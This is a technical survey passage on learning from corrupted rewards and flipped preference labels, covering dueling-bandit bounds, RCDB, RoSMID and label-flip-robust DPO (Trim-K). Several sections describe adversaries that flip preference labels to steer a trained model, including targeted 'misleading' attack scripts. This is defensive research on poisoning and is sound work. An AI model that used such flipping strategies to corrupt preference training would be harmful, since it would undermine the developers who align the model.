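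To tolerate more corruption, the learner would have to keep testing arms that look bad, which raises its regret when no rewards are corrupted. For example, if it assumes a corruption budget of √T, the bound from He and colleagues keeps its regret of order d√T as long as the true corruption is at most √T, but the learner has no useful guarantee if the corruption is much larger.

A weak adversary would have to corrupt the second arm's rewards in all million rounds, which takes about 200,000 units. This is why BARBAR and BARBAT can both keep clean regret low and protect against an unknown budget well above √T, which no learner can do against a strong adversary.

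## Guarantees for preference learners with flipped labels

Guarantees for learning from preference labels also depend on whether the adversary sees the learner's choice. Against a weak adversary, which does not see it, a learner with a fixed set of arms can keep its regret within order C of the uncorrupted rate, where C is the number of flipped labels, without being given C. Against a strong adversary, which does see it, each flip can add much more regret, and whoever runs the learner has to choose in advance how many flips to guard against.

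### Duels among a fixed set of arms

Agarwal, Agarwal and Patil studied this problem in *Stochastic Dueling Bandits with Adversarial Corruption* (2021). Di and colleagues describe their adversary as one that sees the outcomes of all possible duels in a round and changes some of them before the learner picks its pair. According to *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, their learner has regret against the Condorcet winner of order

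K²C/Δ + Σᵢ K² log(K/Δᵢ)/Δᵢ² + Σᵢ log(T)/Δᵢ

with high probability. Here K is the number of arms, Δᵢ is the Condorcet winner's probability of beating arm i minus one half, and Δ is the smallest of these gaps. The learner doesn't need to know C, but corruption is expensive. With 10 arms and gaps of 0.1, each flip adds about 1,000 to the bound, ignoring constants, so the bound exceeds 100,000 after 100 flips.

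*Versatile Dueling Bandits* reduces the penalty to 2 per flip by turning the duel into two ordinary bandit problems. Two copies of a bandit learner each pick one arm of the pair, and the copy whose arm loses the duel receives a loss of 1. The expected regret of the duels equals the average of the two copies' regrets.

For example, suppose the best arm beats the second with probability 0.6 and the third with probability 0.8, and the second beats the third with probability 0.7. If one copy plays the second arm and the other plays the third, their expected losses are 0.3 and 0.7. Against the same opponents, the best arm would have expected losses of 0.2 and 0.4. The copies' regrets are therefore 0.1 and 0.3, and their average, 0.2, is the average regret of the pair. The probability that the second arm beats the third cancels out because the two copies' losses always add to 1.

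An ordinary UCB learner has no guarantee in this arrangement. Each copy's losses depend on the arm its opponent plays, and the opponent keeps changing its mind as it learns. The method therefore uses Tsallis-INF, which tolerates losses that don't follow a fixed distribution. If the adversary makes changes of at most C in total, the clean pseudo-regret is at most

Σᵢ (4 log T + 12)/Δᵢ + 4 log T + 1/Δ + 1.5√K + 8 + 2C.

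With 10 arms, gaps of 0.1, 100,000 rounds and 100 flips, the regret bound is about 5,490, of which corruption accounts for 200. A learner that never played the best arm would have a regret of 10,000. The same algorithm also keeps its regret below 4√(KT) + 1 on any sequence of preference tables, but this second bound measures regret using the tables after tampering.

The two bounds have different rates, and Agarwal and colleagues' holds with high probability, whereas the newer one holds only on average over runs. The reduction also requires a weak adversary, one that decides whether to flip the label before seeing the pair, because each copy's guarantee assumes that the losses of all arms are fixed before the copy draws one.

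### Why Borda regret grows faster

The Borda winner is the arm with the highest average probability of beating the other arms. Saha and colleagues give a learner, Dueling-Exp3, whose expected Borda regret over T rounds with K arms is at most 6(K log K)^(1/3) · T^(2/3), even against an adversary that may choose a new preference table every round. The learner draws both arms independently from the same probabilities q. When arm i is drawn first and beats arm j, the learner adds 1/(K·q(i)·q(j)) to arm i's estimated score. Dividing by q(j) corrects for strong opponents being drawn more often than weak ones, so the estimate matches, on average, arm i's probability of beating a uniformly drawn opponent.

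These estimates would vary greatly if some opponents had almost no chance of being drawn. The learner therefore makes a fixed share of its draws uniformly at random, about 6% for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds. As a result, it keeps drawing poor arms until the end, and each of these draws adds regret.

No learner can avoid this cost. Saha and colleagues prove a lower bound of order K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) using a table that never changes:

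- Half of the arms are good and half are bad.
- Two good arms, or two bad ones, win equally often against each other.
- A good arm beats a bad one with probability 0.9, except that one good arm does so with probability 0.9 + ε.

This exceptional arm is the Borda winner, but duels between good arms give no information about which one it is. To find it, the learner has to pair good arms with bad ones, losing about 0.2 per duel, and it needs on the order of K/ε² such duels. If it settles on the wrong good arm instead, it loses on the order of εT. The two losses are equal at ε = (K/T)^(1/3), about 0.046 for 10 arms and 100,000 rounds, and both are then of order 4,600. An ordinary bandit learner can guarantee a loss of order √(KT), which is 1,000 here. Since the table is constant and no labels are flipped, the T^(2/3) rate comes from the Borda measure and not from the adversary.

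### How RCDB limits the influence of a label

A fixed set of arms poorly models a system that answers a different question every round. Di and colleagues study duels between actions with d known features, where the reward is a weighted sum of the features. Their algorithm, robust contextual dueling bandits (RCDB), has to estimate the weights, θ, from labels that a strong adversary may have flipped.

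Let φᵢ be the difference between the two actions' features in round i, σ the link function, and oᵢ the label that the learner sees, equal to 1 if the first action won and 0 otherwise. RCDB chooses the θ that solves

λθ + Σᵢ wᵢ (σ(φᵢ·θ) − oᵢ) φᵢ = 0.

If every wᵢ were 1, this would be an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit with a small penalty λ on large values of θ. The term in brackets is the model's prediction error. For example, if the model gives the first action a 70% chance of winning and that action wins, the error is −0.3, and the comparison pulls θ towards the winner's features.

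The weight wᵢ depends on how much the learner already knows about similar comparisons. It records this in a matrix,

M = λI + κ Σⱼ wⱼ φⱼφⱼᵀ,

summed over earlier rounds, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. The uncertainty of a comparison is u = √(φᵀM⁻¹φ), which is large when few earlier comparisons involved similar differences in features. RCDB sets

wᵢ = min{1, α/uᵢ}.

RCDB gives familiar comparisons full weight and unfamiliar ones less, in inverse proportion to their uncertainty. It computes these weights from the features alone, without identifying which labels are false.

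A flip changes oᵢ by 1 and so changes the sum in the equation by wᵢφᵢ. Measured in the same units as the uncertainty, the length of this change is wᵢuᵢ, which the weight keeps at or below α. Later comparisons can only enlarge M, so the effect doesn't grow afterwards. Even if all C flips push in the same direction, together they add at most αC to the estimation error. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance between the estimate and the true weights, again measured with M, is at most

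β = √λ·B + √(d log((1 + 2T/λ)/δ)/κ) + αC,

where B is the largest possible length of θ. The second term is the effect of ordinary label noise. Di and colleagues set α to √d/(C√κ), which makes the flips' contribution √(d/κ), no larger than the noise term.

Suppose there is one feature, which differs by 1 in every comparison, the link is logistic, and B = 1. Then λ is 1 and κ is about 0.105. With C = 20, α is about 0.154, and 20 flips add at most 3.1 to the error. If every comparison had full weight, the same argument would allow an added error of up to 20, because a single comparison here can have an uncertainty of up to 1.

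The protection slows learning, since correct labels get the same low weights as flipped ones. In this example, the first comparison has a weight of 0.154, and the weights take roughly 680 comparisons to reach 1. If the learner guards against twice as many flips, α halves and this initial period becomes more than four times as long.

### Choosing the pair

In each round, RCDB picks the actions a and b with the highest value of

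estimated reward of a + estimated reward of b + β·u(a, b),

where u(a, b) is the uncertainty of the comparison. Suppose three answers have estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, and the bonus β·u is 0.5 for comparing the first two and 0.7 for comparing the first and third. Pairing the first answer with itself scores 2.0, the first two together score 2.4, and the first and third score 1.9. RCDB therefore compares the first two. Once the bonus for that comparison falls below 0.1, it can pair the first answer with itself.

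This rule ensures that the learner never loses much without learning something. As long as the estimate is within β of the truth, the regret in a round is at most 2β times the uncertainty of the chosen pair. Comparisons with high uncertainty can't remain common, because each one enlarges M. Di and colleagues add up the uncertainties separately for rounds with full weight and rounds with reduced weight. The first group contributes regret of order d√T/κ and the second of order dC/κ, up to logarithms, so with high probability the clean regret is of order

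(d√T + dC)/κ.

Di and colleagues also prove that no learner can improve on this order for every link function. In the corruption part of their proof, each of d actions has its own feature, one has a reward of 1/4, and the others have a reward of 0. The adversary makes the label a fair coin toss in the first C comparisons between the good action and another. With d = 10 and C = 500, the learner picks two actions per round, or 2,500 in the first 1,250 rounds, so at most five actions can have been picked at least 500 times. If the good action is one of the others, it was absent from more than 750 rounds, each of which adds 0.5 to the regret. The regret is then at least 375, and every label the learner has seen for the good action was a coin toss.

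As with the factor K for corrupted rewards, the factor d in dC comes from the strength of the adversary.

### The slope of the link function

The factor 1/κ can be much larger than d, because the logistic link (also called the sigmoid) is nearly flat at large reward differences. Its slope at a difference of z is 1/(2 + e^z + e^(−z)). Feature vectors have length at most 1 and θ has length at most B, so reward differences can reach 2B, and

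κ = 1/(2 + e^(2B) + e^(−2B)).

For B = 2, this is 1/(2 + 54.6 + 0.02), or about 0.018.

| Parameter radius B | Largest reward difference | Better action's win rate at that difference | κ | 1/κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 88% | 0.105 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 4 | 98.2% | 0.018 | 57 |
| 3 | 6 | 99.75% | 0.0025 | 405 |
| 5 | 10 | 99.995% | 0.000045 | 22,000 |

The factor 1/κ is unavoidable for some link functions. Halving the slope of a link function everywhere and doubling all the rewards leaves the probability of every label unchanged but doubles the regret. The lower bound uses a linear link function, whose slope is equally small whether two actions have nearly equal or very different rewards.

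The logistic link is flat only at large differences. Near zero its slope is 1/4, and a learner that has found the good actions mostly compares options with nearly equal rewards. Di and colleagues' second algorithm, RCDB-S, takes advantage of this. For each comparison it computes an upper limit on the reward difference by adding a margin of error to the estimated difference. It then uses the slope at that limit, which is usually much larger than κ, to measure how much it has learned. Its regret is of order

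dB^(1.5)√T + dBC/κ + d²B²(1/κ² + B/κ).

B^(1.5) replaces the factor 1/κ in the term that grows with T. For B = 2, this reduces the factor from 57 to 2.8.

The corruption term does not improve, because a strong adversary can wait for comparisons on the flat part of the curve, where κ does describe the slope. The factor B makes this term slightly worse. The last term is a fixed amount from the early rounds, when the learner still compares very unequal actions. It can be large, at about 332,000 for d = 5 and B = 2, ignoring constants. Without flips, the expression for RCDB-S is lower than the one for RCDB only after about 1.5 million rounds, though the unknown constants could make that number much larger or smaller.

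### Choosing a tolerance threshold

RCDB needs the number of flips, C, to set α and β. If C is unknown, the designer picks a tolerance threshold C̄ and runs the algorithm as if there were C̄ flips. If the true number of flips is at most C̄, the regret is of order (d√T + dC̄)/κ. If it is higher, the theorem guarantees only that regret is at most of order T, which is true of any learner.

The bound depends on the threshold even if nobody flips a label. Take d = 5, B = 1 and a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms:

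| Threshold C̄ | Bound with 0 flips | Bound with 1,000 flips | Bound with 10,000 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 52,000 | None | None |
| 1,000 | 95,000 | 95,000 | None |
| 10,000 | 524,000 | 524,000 | 524,000 |

The guarantee is lost as soon as the number of flips exceeds the threshold, because β no longer covers the worst case. The learner's regret need not jump at that point, since one more flip adds at most α to the estimation error.

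A threshold of √T, or 1,000 here, only doubles the bound, but He et al.'s impossibility result for strong adversaries means the threshold can't go much higher without loosening the bound further. Di and colleagues note that a general method can convert algorithms that need C as an input into ones that don't, but it works only against weak adversaries.

### People whose errors shrink over time

Most people who give inaccurate feedback aren't trying to mislead anyone. They may not yet know what they like, and their answers improve with experience. Cheng, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback*, model this by limiting how corruption is spread over time. If μ(a) is the true reward of option a, the person prefers a to b in round t with probability

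σ(μ(a) − μ(b) + cₜ), where |cₜ| ≤ c·t^(ρ−1).

Here c is a constant, and ρ is between 0 and 1. The error cₜ can depend on the two options and on everything that happened earlier, so the adversary is strong, but its power declines over time. If c = 1 and ρ = 0.75, the adversary can shift the reward difference by 1 in the first round, by 0.1 in round 10,000 and by about 0.03 in round one million.

These shifts are also much weaker than flips. With a logistic link, a shift of 0.1 raises a 50% win probability to about 52.5%. Over a million rounds, the shifts in this example total at most about 42,000. The logistic function's slope is never above 1/4, so they change at most about 10,500 labels on average.

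Cheng and colleagues prove a lower bound of order d·max{√T, T^ρ} for this adversary, even when the learner knows ρ. The known lower bounds for arbitrary corruption with a total of T^ρ have the same order, although this adversary is milder.

A simplified version of the argument has one feature and a person who rates single options. Let the reward of option a be θa − a²/2, where θ is b or −b and the options lie between −b and b. The best option is a = θ. The adversary cancels the θa term by shifting each rating by at most b², so the ratings contain no information about the sign of θ. A learner that doesn't know the sign can do no better than choose a = 0, which loses b²/2 per round. If b² equals T^(ρ−1), the shift is allowed in every round and the total loss is T^ρ/2, or about 15,800 for ρ = 0.75 and a million rounds.

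In every round, this attack uses the small limit that applies in the last round. The declining limit prevents an adversary from concentrating its corruption in later rounds, but the hardest attack spreads it evenly anyway.

Cheng and colleagues also give a learner, RoSMID, that matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors when given ρ. It compares the current option with a slightly altered one and moves according to the result. It takes smaller steps when ρ is higher, which limits the effect of false answers. The proof requires a continuous range of options and a strongly concave reward, meaning one that curves downwards everywhere by at least a minimum amount.

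If corruption can occur at any time and its total is unknown, the step size involves a trade-off. For a single feature and a total corruption of T^ρ, RoSMID's regret is at most of order

T^a + T^((1−a)/2 + ρ) + T^ρ,

where the designer chooses a between 1/2 and 1. Higher values mean smaller steps. With a million rounds and ρ = 1/2, the largest term is about 31,600 for a = 1/2 and 10,000 for a = 2/3. But Cheng and colleagues prove that, on some instances without corruption, RoSMID's regret is at least of order T^a, which rises from 1,000 to 10,000 between these two settings. This result is more informative than an upper bound alone, because it shows that the extra regret on clean data is real and not just a weakness of the proof.

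The table lists the guarantees for online learners. It omits constants and some logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Order of regret | What the bound measures | Adversary | Must the corruption level be known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | K²C/Δ + Σ K²/Δᵢ² + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | Condorcet regret, high probability | Weak | No |
| *Versatile Dueling Bandits* | C + Σ log(T)/Δᵢ | Clean Condorcet regret, expected | Weak | No |
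| Dueling-Exp3 | K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) | Borda regret on the tables the adversary sets, expected | Oblivious | No |
| RCDB | (d√T + dC)/κ | Clean regret in rewards, high probability | Strong | Yes, or a threshold |
| RCDB-S | dB^(1.5)√T + dBC/κ + a fixed cost | Clean regret in rewards, high probability | Strong | Yes |
| RoSMID | d·max{√T, T^ρ} | Clean regret in win probabilities, expected | Strong, with declining limits | Yes |

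### Random flips in a fixed dataset

Training a model once on stored comparisons leaves no chance to collect more data where the labels look doubtful. How well the model can be protected depends on whether the flips are random or chosen by an attacker. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) say in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that earlier work on robust preference training mainly addresses random noise or shifts in the distribution of preferences. One of their examples is *Provably Robust DPO* by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024).

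If each label is flipped independently with a known probability ε, a standard correction removes the bias exactly. Let ℓ be the training loss for a comparison as labeled, and ℓ′ the loss if the label were reversed. The learner replaces ℓ with

((1 − ε)ℓ − εℓ′)/(1 − 2ε).

Suppose ε is 0.1, and a comparison has a loss of 0.2 with its true label and 1.7 with the false one. In the 90% of cases where the label is true, the corrected loss is 0.0125. In the other 10%, it is 1.8875. The average is 0.2, the same as the loss without flips.

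The correction makes the loss noisier because it divides by 1 − 2ε, where ε is the flip rate. This divisor is 0.8 at a flip rate of 10% but 0.2 at 40%, so the learner needs more data as ε approaches one half. The result is average-case because it assumes the flips are spread at random over the dataset.

An adversary can concentrate the flipped labels on one answer. In the earlier example with 100 answers, flipping all 99 labels that involve the worst answer changes 2% of the data and puts that answer first. Applying the correction with ε = 0.02 doesn't help, because it treats each of the 99 false labels as 98% likely to be true, and the data contain no true label on the same pair to outweigh it.

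### Chosen flips in a fixed dataset

Yang and colleagues study direct preference optimisation (DPO) when an adversary can flip any C of N stored labels. They assume a log-linear model, in which an answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of known features plus a constant for each question. As in RCDB, the feature vectors have length at most 1.

Their defence relies on the fact that flipping a label in such models changes the gradient by the same amount whatever the model currently predicts. Let v be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected answer, and let DPO's scale factor be 1. If the model gives the preferred answer a 70% chance of winning, the comparison contributes −0.3v to the gradient, and training moves the parameters in the opposite direction to the gradient. With the label flipped, the comparison contributes 0.7v. The difference is v, as it would be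 for any other percentage. The developer can therefore calculate the effect of flipping each label on the gradient before training starts, without knowing which labels are false.

The first method, Trim-K, removes the C comparisons with the longest v and trains on the rest. (K is the paper's symbol for the number of flips.) If δ is the longest v that remains, the flips that survive can shift the average gradient by at most Cδ/(N − C). Removing comparisons also changes the gradient on clean data, by at most

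(Cδ + the sum of the C longest lengths)/N,

which is never more than 4C/N.

Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons, of which 500 have length 2 and the rest have length 0.5, and the adversary can flip 500 labels. After trimming, the flips can shift the gradient by at most 0.026. Trimming alone can shift the gradient on clean data by at most 0.125, so the total shift is at most 0.151.

Ordinary DPO has a lower worst case in this example. The adversary can shift DPO's gradient by at most 500 × 2/10,000 = 0.1 by flipping the 500 longest comparisons. The same is true in general, because the bound for Trim-K includes the sum of the C longest lengths divided by N, which is the worst case for ordinary DPO. The bound therefore can't show that trimming helps. Trimming helps if the removed comparisons would have pulled the model in nearly the same average direction as the others. Its effect on clean data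 is then close to zero, and the total in the example falls to about 0.026. Yang and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't rank the methods.

The gradient bound, divided by the curvature μ of the training loss, limits how far the trained weights can be from those of ordinary DPO on clean data, for any length of training. The curvature measures how firmly the data determine the weights. This result requires two assumptions. Training must stay within a distance R of the original model, and the remaining comparisons must contain some information about every direction in which training moves the weights. If the dataset hardly covers some direction, μ is close to zero and the bound is useless.

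In the example, μ = 0.01 would give a maximum distance of 15. If R is 5, this is an empty statement, because two models within 5 units of the same point are never more than 10 apart. Yang and colleagues therefore also study versions with a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original model. The bound becomes

(0.151 + λR)/(μ + λ),

or about 5.9 for λ = 0.1. As λ increases, it approaches R, since a strongly penalised model barely moves from its starting point, whether or not the labels are false.

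A second method, Soft-Trim-K, keeps all comparisons but reduces the weight of the C longest. The r-th longest gets weight e^(−(C+1−r)/τ). With C = 500 and τ = 200, the longest gets weight 0.08 and the 500th longest gets 0.995. A small τ gives almost the same result as removing the C longest comparisons, and a large τ gives almost the same result as ordinary DPO.

Trim-K and RCDB both limit the influence of comparisons that could do the most harm. RCDB's measure of potential harm depends on how many similar comparisons it has already collected, while Trim-K's depends only on the length of v. Trim-K may therefore keep a comparison with a short v even when it is the only evidence about some feature. RCDB can also collect more comparisons of that kind later, but with a fixed dataset there may be no remedy. For example, if the better of two answers won 14 of 20 comparisons and an adversary flipped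 five of those wins, it would be left with nine, and no training method could recover the true order from these labels alone.

Yang and colleagues tested their methods on 160,000 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the divergence between each trained model and ordinary DPO trained on clean labels, where 0 means no difference. When the attack flipped the longest comparisons, ordinary DPO had a divergence of 0.155, Soft-Trim-K 0.064 and Trim-K 0.018. Trimming is designed for this attack, since the defender removes exactly the labels that the adversary flipped.

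Trimming made much less difference against an attack that steered the model towards a chosen target. With the same penalty for moving away from the original model, DPO's divergence was 0.130 without trimming and 0.118 with it. In further tests on three datasets, the penalised versions did better than ordinary DPO when the adversary flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could change the model more than the attack did.

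The developer has to set the assumed number of flips in advance, as with RCDB's threshold. If the number is too low, the guarantee no longer holds, and if it is too high, the method discards or downweights more clean data than necessary.

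## Simulated attacks compared with proven bounds

Di and colleagues tested RCDB, their learner for flipped preference labels, in a simulation small enough to compare with its theorem number by number. The problem has 5 features and 32 actions. Each feature of an action is either 1/√5 or −1/√5, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations. A random draw sets the true weights, scaled to length 2, and labels follow the logistic link. Each run lasts 2,000 rounds, and the adversary may flip 45 labels, or about 2% of them. It follows one of four scripts:

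- The greedy attack flips every label in the first 45 rounds.
- The random attack flips each label with a fixed probability until it has used all 45 flips.
- The "adversarial" attack flips a label only if it names the truly better action.
- The "misleading" attack picks one inferior action and makes it win all its comparisons until the flips run out.

Suppose the better action wins 70% of the time. The greedy attack then makes about 31 true labels false, but its other 14 flips correct labels that were already wrong. The "adversarial" attack flips only true labels and leaves the natural errors in place, so every label is wrong for about the first 64 rounds. Regret was much higher under this attack than under the greedy one.

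The three rivals, MaxInP, CoLSTIM and MaxPairUCB, weight every comparison equally. MaxPairUCB chooses pairs by the same rule as RCDB, so comparing the two isolates the effect of RCDB's weights. RCDB had the lowest mean regret over 10 runs under the greedy and random attacks, and Di and colleagues describe it as very robust under the other two attacks. CoLSTIM was the strongest rival under the greedy and random attacks but the most vulnerable to the misleading attack, so testing only one attack could have changed the rivals' ranking.

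RCDB received the exact number of flips, which a deployed learner would not know. The rivals also had an advantage, because the experimenters tuned them separately for each attack. Suppose one setting gives a rival a regret of 200 under attack X and 800 under attack Y, and another setting gives the reverse. Separate tuning yields 200 under both attacks, but either setting alone gives 800 under one of them. In general, a rival's worst regret across attacks is never higher with separate tuning than with the best single setting.

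None of the four scripts uses RCDB's weights or its current estimates, so the test does not include an attack designed against RCDB itself.

In a second test, Di and colleagues used only the greedy attack and varied the number of flips from 20 to 200 in steps of 20. Regret rose roughly in proportion to the number of flips, and RCDB's was well below its rivals'. But they set RCDB's parameters from the number of flips, so the ten points on its curve come from ten differently tuned learners. Someone who deploys RCDB has to pick one tolerance threshold and keep it. To plot a curve for that case, one would fix the threshold at, say, 100 and increase the number of flips past it.

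### The theorem at 2,000 rounds

RCDB's regret bound is of order d√T/κ + dC/κ, where κ is the smallest slope of the link function. With weights of length 2, κ is about 0.018 and each term is about 12,700, so their sum is about 25,000 before constants or logarithms.

Regret in this test can't exceed 16,000. Rewards lie between −2 and 2, so the two choices in a round together lose at most 8 units. A learner that picked both actions at random would lose no more than 8,000, because the average reward over the 32 actions is 0.

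The proof by Di and colleagues also gives explicit constants. Including them, with a failure probability of 0.01, raises the bound to about 3 million. If the number of flips grew as √T, this bound would fall below the largest possible regret only after roughly 570 million rounds.

Ignoring constants, the theorem's upper bound on regret rises linearly from about 18,000 at 20 flips to about 69,000 at 200, and the measured regret also grew roughly linearly. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an upper bound that is linear in C also permits regret that hardly grows.

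With the theorem's parameters, β, the factor that scales RCDB's bonus for uncertain pairs, would be about 81 in this test. The largest available bonus would then stay above 30 for all 2,000 rounds, while the true rewards of two actions never total more than 4. RCDB would therefore choose almost every pair for its uncertainty and lose about as much as a learner that picks at random. To do much better within 2,000 rounds, it needs a far smaller bonus, which the theorem doesn't cover. The description of the test doesn't give the value of β used.

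### BARBAR over a million rounds

For two arms with a gap of 0.1, a million rounds and δ = 0.01, the part of BARBAR's regret bound that doesn't depend on corruption is about 1,100, ignoring constants. Without corruption, UCB has a similar bound of about 8 log(T)/Δ, or 1,105, because it stops playing the worse arm once twice that arm's confidence margin is smaller than the gap.

The algorithm's actual schedule gives a very different number. Gupta and colleagues set

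λ = 1024 · ln((8K/δ) log₂ T),

which is about 10,600 here, and BARBAR plans λ pulls of each arm in the first epoch. The next epochs, with no corruption, are as follows:

| Epoch | Planned pulls of each arm | Rounds played by the end of the epoch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,600 | 21,000 |
| 2 | 42,500 | 106,000 |
| 3 | 170,000 | 446,000 |
| 4 | 680,000 | 1,805,000 |

BARBAR splits its plays equally between the arms until the estimated gap exceeds the epoch's minimum value, which first happens at the end of the fourth epoch. A run of a million rounds ends before then, so BARBAR plays the worse arm about 500,000 times and loses about 50,000 units of reward, the same as a learner that tosses a coin every round. Even after the split becomes unequal, each completed epoch adds at least about 106,000 units to the loss.

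A plot of regret against corruption would nevertheless make BARBAR look perfectly robust. A weak adversary would need about 7,000 units of corruption to make BARBAR favour the worse arm in the first epoch, and more in later epochs. An adversary with a budget of 5,000 almost certainly couldn't change BARBAR's equal split between the arms, so the curve would be flat at 50,000. Active arm elimination's regret on this instance is about 1,110 without corruption and 100,000 after an attack with 266 units.

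Exp3's guarantee is better than BARBAR's actual performance here. Exp3's corrupted pseudo-regret is at most about 1,670, and clean regret exceeds corrupted regret by at most 2C, where C is the corruption budget. Its expected clean regret is therefore below 50,000 for any budget up to about 24,000, even though its guarantee looks much weaker when written in orders of magnitude.

For BARBAT, Hu and Chen use a leading constant of 256 instead of 1024. The same calculation gives a regret of about 42,000 after a million rounds.

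To make either algorithm learn within a practical number of rounds, an experimenter has to shrink these constants. Dividing BARBAR's λ by 1,000 would reduce the regret to about 660 if all the algorithm's estimates were accurate. But the proof requires the noise in each arm's average to stay below one-sixteenth of the current gap estimate. For the better arm, that limit is about ten standard deviations of the noise with the original λ, but a third of a standard deviation with the smaller λ, so the noise exceeds it about three times in four.

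The published λ is larger than necessary. With λ at a tenth of that value, the noise in the better arm's average exceeds the limit about once in 600 epochs, so the argument nearly always holds. The regret is then about 26,000, still more than 20 times UCB's bound. A simulation with a much smaller constant can show that the basic design works against the scripted attacks, but it runs a different algorithm from the one in the theorem, so the guarantee doesn't cover it and its results aren't evidence about the proven version. Researchers could narrow this gap by counting how often the proof's condition fails in their runs.

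### Learners ranked differently by bounds and by simulations

In *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025) modelled a website that shows each user a ranked list as a cascading bandit, in which the user reads from the top and clicks the first attractive item. The learner earns 1 if there is a click and learns nothing about the items below the clicked one. They took click probabilities from ratings of 529 pizza restaurants on Yelp, 500 films on MovieLens and 500 artists on LastFM. The learner showed lists of d = 10 items for 40,000 rounds, and the adversary reversed all observed clicks for up to the first 25% of the rounds.

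The paper's own learner, M²UCB-V, divides an item's past feedback into blocks, records whether most users in each block clicked, and averages the results. It then converts this average into a click probability. For example, if an item's click probability is 0.3, most users click in 21.6% of blocks of three, so the learner converts 0.216 back to 0.3. A few false clicks have little effect because they rarely change a block's majority. The table compares the corruption terms in the bounds with the simulated clean regret.

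| Learner | Effect of corruption in the bound | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| CascadeUCB-V | No guarantee | Beat CascadeCBARBAR in several settings |
| FTRL | No guarantee for this click model | Excellent without corruption, worst above 5% |
| CascadeRAC | Multiplies the uncorrupted regret | Worst without corruption, narrowly best on LastFM from 20% |
| CascadeCBARBAR | Adds order dC | Slow to converge |
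| M²UCB-V | Adds order KC | Best on Yelp and MovieLens from 5% to 25%, and on LastFM from 5% to 15% |

The clearest reversal is between CascadeUCB-V, which has no protection against corruption, and CascadeCBARBAR, an adaptation of the BARBAR approach. Ghaffari and colleagues report that M²UCB-V had 97.35% less regret than CascadeUCB-V and 98.41% less than CascadeCBARBAR. If both percentages come from the same setting, CascadeUCB-V's regret was about 60% of CascadeCBARBAR's. According to Ghaffari and colleagues, this happened because the false clicks stopped in the middle of an epoch and CascadeCBARBAR couldn't use the accurate feedback until the epoch ended.

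The simulated CascadeCBARBAR can't have used the constants in its published description. With those constants, its first epoch would last more than a billion rounds for 500 items and lists of 10, but the simulated version finished an epoch and converged within 40,000 rounds. The unprotected learner therefore beat a version of CascadeCBARBAR that the regret bound doesn't cover.

A similar question applies to M²UCB-V, whose analysis uses copies of the learner that assume 0, 1, 2, 4 or more corrupted rounds. A copy that assumes C corrupted rounds first explores for 10KC rounds. If 5% of the rounds are corrupted, C is 2,000, and the copy with the right assumption would explore for about 10 million rounds. Only copies that assume at most 4 corrupted rounds would finish exploring before the simulation ends. So unless the experimenters used smaller constants, M²UCB-V succeeded because of copies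 that greatly underestimated the corruption. The bound for choosing among the copies has a leading constant of 10,000 and exceeds two billion divided by the gap, although no learner can lose more than 40,000.

The LastFM results also reverse the order suggested by the bounds. At 20% corruption, CascadeRAC had slightly lower regret than M²UCB-V, even though the expression in its bound is more than a million times as large.

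Without constants, the full bounds rank the two learners in the same order as the simulations. CascadeCBARBAR's bound is higher than M²UCB-V's at every corruption level in the test because its uncorrupted term, d²K log²(T)/Δ, is so large. Its corruption term, dC, is smaller than M²UCB-V's KC by a factor of 50, so comparing only the corruption terms would suggest another reversal.

All of these results come from one attack, with all the corruption at the start. This timing favors learners that update continuously, because they begin to recover as soon as the corruption ends. It is also easier to handle in theory, since the restarts that Gupta and colleagues describe are enough to limit the damage for ordinary bandits in this case.

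### Flipped labels in preference data

Another reversal occurs in preference training for language models. The bound for Trim-K is never better than the worst case for ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO). Yet in tests by Yang and colleagues with 30% of labels flipped, trimming reduced the divergence from a model trained on clean labels by 88% under one attack and 9% under another.

The bound is too loose to predict either result. Suppose every comparison has a feature difference of length 1 and DPO's scale factor is 1. With 30% of labels flipped, the bound allows trimming and the attack together to shift the average gradient by about 1.03. The average gradient is never longer than 1, so the bound doesn't rule out training in the wrong direction.

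A flip rate of 30% is high. The theory and the main experiments use models that weight fixed features, and Yang and colleagues call their tests with small nonlinear models preliminary. The experiments therefore can't establish how many false labels would change the behaviour of a full language model, whose features also change during training.

### Lower and upper estimates of the worst case

Let L(A, ω) be a learner's regret under attack A when the chance events come out as ω. If A₀ is the simulated attack and B is a proven bound on expected regret, then

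E[L(A₀, ω)] ≤ max over A of E[L(A, ω)] ≤ B,

where the maximum covers every attack within the budget. The simulation estimates the left side. The true worst case lies somewhere between that estimate and the bound.

The loss caused by a simulated attack is sometimes close to the upper bound. Active arm elimination can lose at most 100,000 in a million rounds with a gap of 0.1, and the attack with 266 units of corruption causes almost that much loss. For RCDB in the 2,000-round test, the worst case lies somewhere between the highest regret that any attack has caused and the trivial limit of 16,000, because the theorem doesn't give a smaller upper bound.

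A simulated attack can be validly compared with a proven bound only if both involve the same learner, with the same constants, and the same kind of regret. The simulated adversary must also belong to the class the theorem covers. If a simulated strong adversary causes more regret than a bound for weak adversaries allows, the result doesn't contradict the bound.

Experimenters who try several attacks can combine the results in two ways. They can average each attack over the runs and report the highest mean, or find the worst attack in each run and average those values. The second number is never lower, because the worst attack in a run does at least as much damage as any particular attack:

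max over A of E[L(A, ω)] ≤ E[max over A of L(A, ω)].

The difference can be large. Suppose attacks X and Y cause the following regrets:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack X | 100 | 700 | 100 | 700 | 400 |
| Attack Y | 700 | 100 | 700 | 100 | 400 |
| Worse of the two | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 | 700 |

An attacker who has to commit to X or Y before the run causes a mean regret of 400. To reach 700, the attacker would have to know which attack will work in that run. An adaptive attacker, who can watch the first rounds before deciding, may cause a mean regret between 400 and 700.

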